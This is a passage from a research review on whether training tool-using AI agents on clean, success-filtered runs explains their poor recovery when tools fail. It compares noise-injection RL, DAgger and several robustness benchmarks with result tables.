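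The results differed because the agents improved by different amounts at the task itself. Clean RL added 11.2 points on clean retail tasks, enough to outweigh the wider gap between clean and noisy performance. On the clean single-turn benchmark it added only 3.0 points, too little to outweigh the gap. A developer who looks only at success under noise would accept clean RL on the retail tasks and reject it on the single-turn benchmark, although robustness relative to clean performance fell in both.

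The form of training may also matter. Even in the clean environment, the agents that Chen and colleagues trained could see the results of their tool calls and respond to them. Training on single calls gives no such practice. If this explains the difference, RL over whole conversations should harm an agent's response to tool errors less than RL on single calls does. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough check, because it includes several RL-trained models and the models they started from.

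| Starting model | RL method | Accuracy after tool errors before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ToolRL | 36.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL | 37.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ToolRL | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoopTool | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | MUA-RL | 38.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | MUA-RL | 49.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | LoopTool | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | MUA-RL | 37.7 | 46.6 |

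MUA-RL trains agents through whole conversations with simulated users. It improved accuracy after tool errors by 6.9 and 8.9 points at two model sizes, but reduced it by 7.2 points at the third, Qwen3-14B. ToolRL reduced accuracy for all three of its models. These results loosely fit the explanation, but the Qwen3-14B result is evidence against it, and the two methods also differ in data and model size.

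### How much disturbance an agent can learn from

Too much noise can prevent an agent from learning the task. Chen and colleagues tested this on the food-delivery tasks by removing parts of NoisyAgent. When every run had noise, instead of at most half, success on noisy tasks fell from 21.5% to 13.3%, which is worse than clean RL (16.0%) and little better than the untrained model (11.8%). Success on clean tasks also fell, from 22.3% to 14.8%. When they kept the mix of clean and noisy runs but held the difficulty of the noise constant from the start, success fell only to 20.0% on noisy tasks and 21.5% on clean ones.

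Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, measured more directly how much tool failures in training reduce performance. Their agents plan trips with six search tools and have to meet several conditions, such as a budget, dietary requirements and a ban on invented facts. During RL, each tool call had a fixed probability of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied this probability between 0% and 10% and tested the resulting 3-billion-parameter agents without any failures.

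Failure rates up to 5% made little difference. At 10%, training became slower and less stable, and test scores fell clearly on every measure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reward, since the agent succeeded in fewer runs and had less to learn from.

If 10% of tool calls failed, most runs would contain at least one failure. The successful demonstrations that the researchers used before RL contained 9.2 tool calls on average. At that length, about 38% of runs would contain at least one failure at a rate of 5% per call, and about 62% would at a rate of 10%. The agent began RL with a success rate of about 12%. If any failure ruined the run, its starting success rate would be about 7.6% at the 5% failure rate and 4.6% at the 10% rate.

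The effect on GRPO can then be large. If each task had eight runs, as in this study, and only complete success were rewarded, groups with no success would give no training signal. At the start of training, about 35% of groups would have no success even without tool failures. That share would rise to about 53% at a tool failure rate of 5% and 68% at 10%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the actual reward included some partial credit and an agent can recover from some failures, but they illustrate why the problem can grow quickly when tasks are long.

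Training only on difficult tasks had a similar effect in the same study, even without tool failures. An agent trained only on trips with many conditions succeeded on 25.9% of the test tasks, compared with 49.9% for an agent trained on the same number of tasks of mixed difficulty. The easier tasks apparently gave the second agent enough successes to learn from. Mixing clean and noisy runs may help NoisyAgent for the same reason.

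Because the tests contained no failures, the study shows how much failure injection hurt performance when tools worked, but not whether it helped when they failed. An agent trained with a 10% failure rate might plan worse when every tool works and still do better when some fail. It may also do no better, since in the Indoor-Training Effect some agents trained without noise handled noise better than those trained with it. The message that a tool is unavailable also complicates what the agent might learn, because it suggests that the tool is gone when the next call to it would work at least nine times in ten.

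The 3-billion-parameter tool-calling model was trained with perturbations in every task and did not lose accuracy on clean ones. Its tasks needed only one response, and it already solved about three-fifths of the clean ones before training. This suggests that the safe amount of perturbation depends on how often the agent can still succeed, so no single percentage would suit every task. Chen and colleagues avoid having to guess the amount in advance by raising the difficulty only when the agent copes with the current level.

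### Asking a teacher about the agent's own mistakes

With domain randomisation, the developer chooses which disturbances to add. DAgger finds states missing from the training data by letting the agent make mistakes, and an expert then shows what to do next. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that fix software bugs. The students were 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

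At each turn, the program picks either the student or the teacher to act, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's answer in either case. As in the original DAgger, the teacher acts more often early on, when the student is weak. In another version, the student works alone up to a randomly chosen turn, and the teacher finishes the task.

Li and colleagues compared both versions with three other kinds of training. SFT used only the teacher's successful runs, so "clean" here means filtered for success. In on-policy distillation, the student takes every action, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The third was GRPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults.

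| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student acts first, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger solved about 20 more tasks than SFT with the smaller student and about 30 more with the larger one. It solved about 17 or 18 more than on-policy distillation at each size, a small enough difference that repeating the experiment would be useful. GRPO made almost no difference, but it trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338, so this result is weak evidence about RL in general.

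The researchers also checked whether the gain came from training on the states that SFT leaves out. They let each student work on 100 tasks and measured how far its choices differed from the teacher's in the states the student reached, using the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 under SFT, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while it stayed near 0.10 under DAgger. More training on the teacher's runs eventually made the student worse at imitating the teacher in states the student reached itself, as one would expect from the theory of compounding error.

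The types of failure also changed. SFT raised the share of runs in which the smaller student submitted a solution from 52.1% to 97.6%, and DAgger's share was similar at 97.9%. Among submitted solutions that failed, a language-model judge attributed 20.3% to syntax or runtime errors after SFT and 15.9% after DAgger. Among runs without a submission, the judge found fewer repetitive loops after DAgger, but each method had only about ten such runs, too few to support a conclusion.

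This is good evidence that learning from the student's own states improves its ordinary performance on unseen tasks. Li and colleagues did not perturb the tools, so their result doesn't show that the student would cope with a new fault. Researchers could combine DAgger with failure injection by adding timeouts while the student works and recording the teacher's response to each one. The outcome would then depend on whether the teacher retries and stops at the right times.

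## Do current models fail under perturbation because of clean training?

Strong models usually do worse when their tools fail. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Results like this look like support for the claim, but companies don't publish the training data of closed models, and a drop has at least four possible causes:

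- The perturbed task is harder for any agent. The only booking tool may be down all day.
- Information is missing. The tool may return a list of flights without the fares, and the agent may have no other way to find them.
- The software around the model handles the error badly. It may end the run at the first error, or repeat a payment without asking the model.
- The model trained on clean data and never learned what to do.

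Several of these can act at once, and a benchmark score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### What an ideal agent could reach

Suppose an agent books 80% of the requested flights when its tools work and 60% when researchers make them fail. If the failures make 38% of the bookings impossible, even an ideal agent would reach only 62%. The 20-point drop is then weak evidence of a training problem, because better training could recover at most 2 points. But if every failure disappears on a second attempt, an ideal agent could reach 100%, and the real agent would fall short by 40 points, twice its shortfall with working tools.

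"Ideal" here means the best possible policy with the same observations, tools and step limit. Such a policy can't detect a wrong fare if nothing it observes reveals the error.

The step limit can greatly affect an agent's success rate. Suppose a task needs ten successful calls, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. With a limit of 11 calls, an agent can complete the task only if at most one call fails, so even perfect retrying succeeds only about 70% of the time. With 13 calls, it would succeed about 97% of the time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls at random and reports a noticeable drop in performance even when only 10% are rejected. Without the ideal agent's score at that rate, it is hard to say how much of the drop better training could prevent.

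### Visible and silent failures

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (June 2026) come closer to knowing the highest achievable score. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. They worked out every valid sequence of calls for a task before writing the request, so they know that a correct response exists even when a tool fails.

The failures are either visible or silent. A visible failure returns an error message, whereas a silent one returns a normal-looking but wrong answer, such as the weather for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. Both kinds can be permanent or temporary, and if the failure is temporary, a second call works. A language model generated the wrong answers, with instructions to make the errors obvious to common sense.

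Nine models attempted the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and described how to respond. The table gives the task completion rates for four of them.

| Model and prompt | No failure | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
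| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warning | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standard | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warning | 68.0 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, standard | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, warning | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

According to the paper, runs without failures always used the standard prompt, so the two figures in that column should differ only by chance. They differ by up to 3.5 points across the nine models.

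DeepSeek-V4-Pro and all three Qwen models did about as well with a visible temporary failure as with none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points, but the warning restored almost all of them. The warning didn't change Claude's weights, so the model already knew how to recover. Clean training can't have left it without that skill, but might explain why it needed a reminder.

Silent failures lowered scores much more. Gemini completed 6.8% of tasks with a temporary silent failure under the standard prompt and 43.3% with the warning. So in many of these tasks, the wrong answer contained enough information for Gemini to notice the problem, but Gemini rarely acted on it without the warning. Even with the warning, it scored well below its failure-free result.

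### When stopping is the right answer

Part of the loss from permanent failures depends on how ToolMaze defines success. A quarter of its tasks have only one possible path. If a tool on that path fails permanently, the agent passes only if it stops without calling the later tools. With the standard prompt, no model passed more than 9% of these tasks after a visible permanent failure. With the warning, Gemini's score rose from 9% to 60%.

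If the claim is true, agents should score low here, because data filtered for success contain no runs in which stopping was right. Lv and colleagues also found that agents seldom refuse when they should. But ToolMaze's standard prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention stopping, so an agent that carries on with the remaining steps may just be following its instructions.

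The same kind of failure did far less harm when another tool could directly replace the broken one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate on these tasks fell from 74% to 68%, compared with a fall from 82% to 5% on the single-path tasks. When the replacement required a different sequence of several tools, the rate fell from 74% to 38%, which is better evidence of difficulty with replanning.

### Larger models

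Zhu and colleagues also compared recovery with model size in the six models with public weights. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate without failures rose by 17.9 points, but the rate of recovery from failures rose by only 4.9 points. They conclude that recovery doesn't emerge naturally from scale and may need its own training signal.

The evidence for this is thin. Three of the six models come from the Qwen family, and their success rates without failures were nearly identical (41.5%, 42.3% and 42.0%), although the largest has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The upward trend must therefore come mostly from differences between developers, whose models also differ in training data and methods. Low scores on tasks where the agent should stop also reduce the measure of recovery. Clean training could explain the slower growth, but these results don't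 show that it does.

### Noise chosen to do damage

AgentNoiseBench (Wang et al., February 2026) tested 24 models on customer service, search, and everyday services such as food delivery. Noise lowered their scores by 20.8% on average. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. OpenAI's o3 fell from 70% to 68% with noisy users and 57% with noisy tools.

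The researchers took the types of noise from real interaction logs, but they tuned the prompt that generates the noise to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, so the results probably overstate the effect of ordinary faults. They also required each task to remain solvable, but noise can still make a solvable task harder. If two tools give different fares and nothing shows which is right, an agent can reach the correct answer by luck, and even the best policy will sometimes fail.

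Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the losses. They suggest that pretraining helps models understand badly worded requests, whereas a faulty tool removes the evidence an agent needs. They also report that models that reason at length before answering are often less robust, which they attribute to developers filtering noise out of the models' training data. They didn't test this second explanation by changing the training data.

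Their own results also cast doubt on whether reasoning makes models more fragile. Seven models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. With noisy tools on τ²-bench, five of them kept a larger share of their original score when reasoning was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. Results on the search tasks were mixed. Reasoning doesn't seem to make models generally more fragile in these comparisons, so there may be no such effect for filtered training data to explain.

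### A study that found little damage

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used 12 metrics to measure the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tested them on tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified.

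To test robustness to faults, they injected errors with a probability of 0.2 and divided accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, capping the ratio at 1. Most models scored near the maximum, both on this test and when the researchers changed the names and formats used by the tools. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found that small models trained with SFT on recorded runs often did much worse when actions were renamed.

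The faults may have been easier to overcome than those in ToolMaze. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.2, three attempts in a row fail less than 1% of the time, so simple retries would be enough. But retries can't fix a permanent failure or reveal a silent one. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent program per benchmark, and another might handle errors differently. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that agent rankings change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software and the judge.

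Rewording the instructions affected many models more than tool faults did. Clean training alone doesn't easily explain this, since training data surely contain many ways of phrasing a request. But Zhou and colleagues found that typos and paraphrases did less harm than tool errors, so which does more harm may depend on the tasks and on how much the wording changes.

The good results can't show whether clean training causes failures either. The models may have handled the perturbations because they had learned enough in pretraining, or because their developers had trained them on tool failures.

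### Errors in the surrounding software

A fault in the surrounding software can lower an agent's score no matter how well its model was trained. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., October 2026) studied a case where a server carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. For the booking agent, the airline would have issued the ticket, but the agent would see only a timeout.

Each agent ran every task twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. The recovery rate is how often the agent succeeded with the fault in cases where it had succeeded without it, which excludes tasks it couldn't do anyway. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs without a fault and had a recovery rate of 46.7%.

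Success depended heavily on how the software and the server handled retries. When the software simply repeated failed calls, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate action, such as a second payment. An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. With the same models, adding a key to each request raised success from 40% to 100% for renewing a subscription and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer.

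Only three of the 12 test tasks used servers that supported these keys. Across all 12, recovery rose from 42.8% to 53.5%. The 95% interval for that gain was 0 to 24 points. Recovery was almost the same under two agent frameworks (47.0% and 46.5%), so how software handles an error can matter more than the choice of framework.

Lost confirmations also show how missing information limits even an ideal agent. If the agent can't check whether a payment went through and the server doesn't recognise repeats, it has to risk either paying twice or not paying at all, however much it has trained on timeouts.

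Sah and colleagues report that two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, also did worse at recovery than at the task itself. Most of the other results here come from models released by mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

### Using one model's score to judge another

When several models face the same failures in the same software, the best score gives a minimum for what an ideal agent could reach. In the August 2026 results from Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, three models did almost equally well on a set of 473 retail tasks until the tools began to fail:

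| Model | Working tools (%) | Failing tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 25.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 43.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0 | 61.3 |

An ideal agent could therefore complete at least about 61% of these tasks with failing tools. Qwen3-4B fell 36 points short of that, so most of its 47-point drop was avoidable. The comparison doesn't show why it fell short, because the models differ in size and design as well as in training.

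*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) specifies how likely each simulated tool is to fail, then uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices with uncertain results, to find the workflow with the highest expected success rate. Models completed 62.1% of tasks on average when the prompt included this workflow, 54.3% when it included a flawed workflow, and 50.8% when it asked them to reason step by step instead.

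Better instructions added 11.3 points without any training. The 62.1% isn't the ceiling, however, because it is lowered by the models' mistakes in carrying out the workflow. To measure the ceiling, the researchers would have to run a program that follows the best policy exactly in the same environment. They could then compare its score with the models'.

### Changing only the training

A ceiling shows how much of an agent's drop in performance was avoidable, but not whether clean training caused the avoidable part. Testing this requires comparing two copies of the same model that differ only in whether their training included failures. The experiments by Lv and colleagues on map tools and by Zhou and colleagues on a 3-billion-parameter model come close to this design.

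Chen, Nguyen and colleagues made a related comparison by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with RL on tasks with failing tools. They also tested each model with notes in its prompt. The notes listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often runs recovered from each type of error. The table shows success on 402 held-out retail tasks.

| Version | 4B, working tools | 4B, failing tools | 8B, working tools | 8B, failing tools |
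|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 20.1 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Original with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 57.2 | 39.3 |
| After RL | 64.5 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 37.4 |
| After RL, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 | 59.4 | 41.4 |

RL on failures raised the smaller model's success with failing tools by 6.3 points but hardly changed its score with working tools, so the improvement probably came from better recovery rather than greater skill at the tasks. But the failures had lowered the original model's score by 44.2 points, and RL recovered only about a seventh of that. The notes recovered more without any training. The gain from RL also carried over only weakly to other settings, with 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate test of tool use.

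These figures are a provisional estimate of what training can do. The notes were in the prompt during RL, so the model may have learned to rely on them. In the version that used notes at test time, the program also updated the estimates after each task based on whether the agent had succeeded, an advantage that an agent in use may lack. Finally, the comparison is with the original model. A third copy, given the same amount of RL with working tools, would show how much of the gain came from training on failures.

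With such a control and a known ceiling, researchers could estimate how much clean training contributes to the shortfall. Suppose an ideal agent would score 90% with failing tools, and the copy trained on clean runs scores 60%. If an otherwise identical copy trained with failures scores 85%, the lack of failures in training accounts for 25 of the 30 points. If that copy scores 62%, it accounts for only 2, and most of the shortfall has some other cause or needs a different kind of training.

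Outside researchers can't run this test on closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, because they can't retrain them from an earlier stage with different data. They can run it on models with public weights, but the original training of those models may have included tool failures that the developers haven't described, so even the "clean" copy might not be entirely clean.
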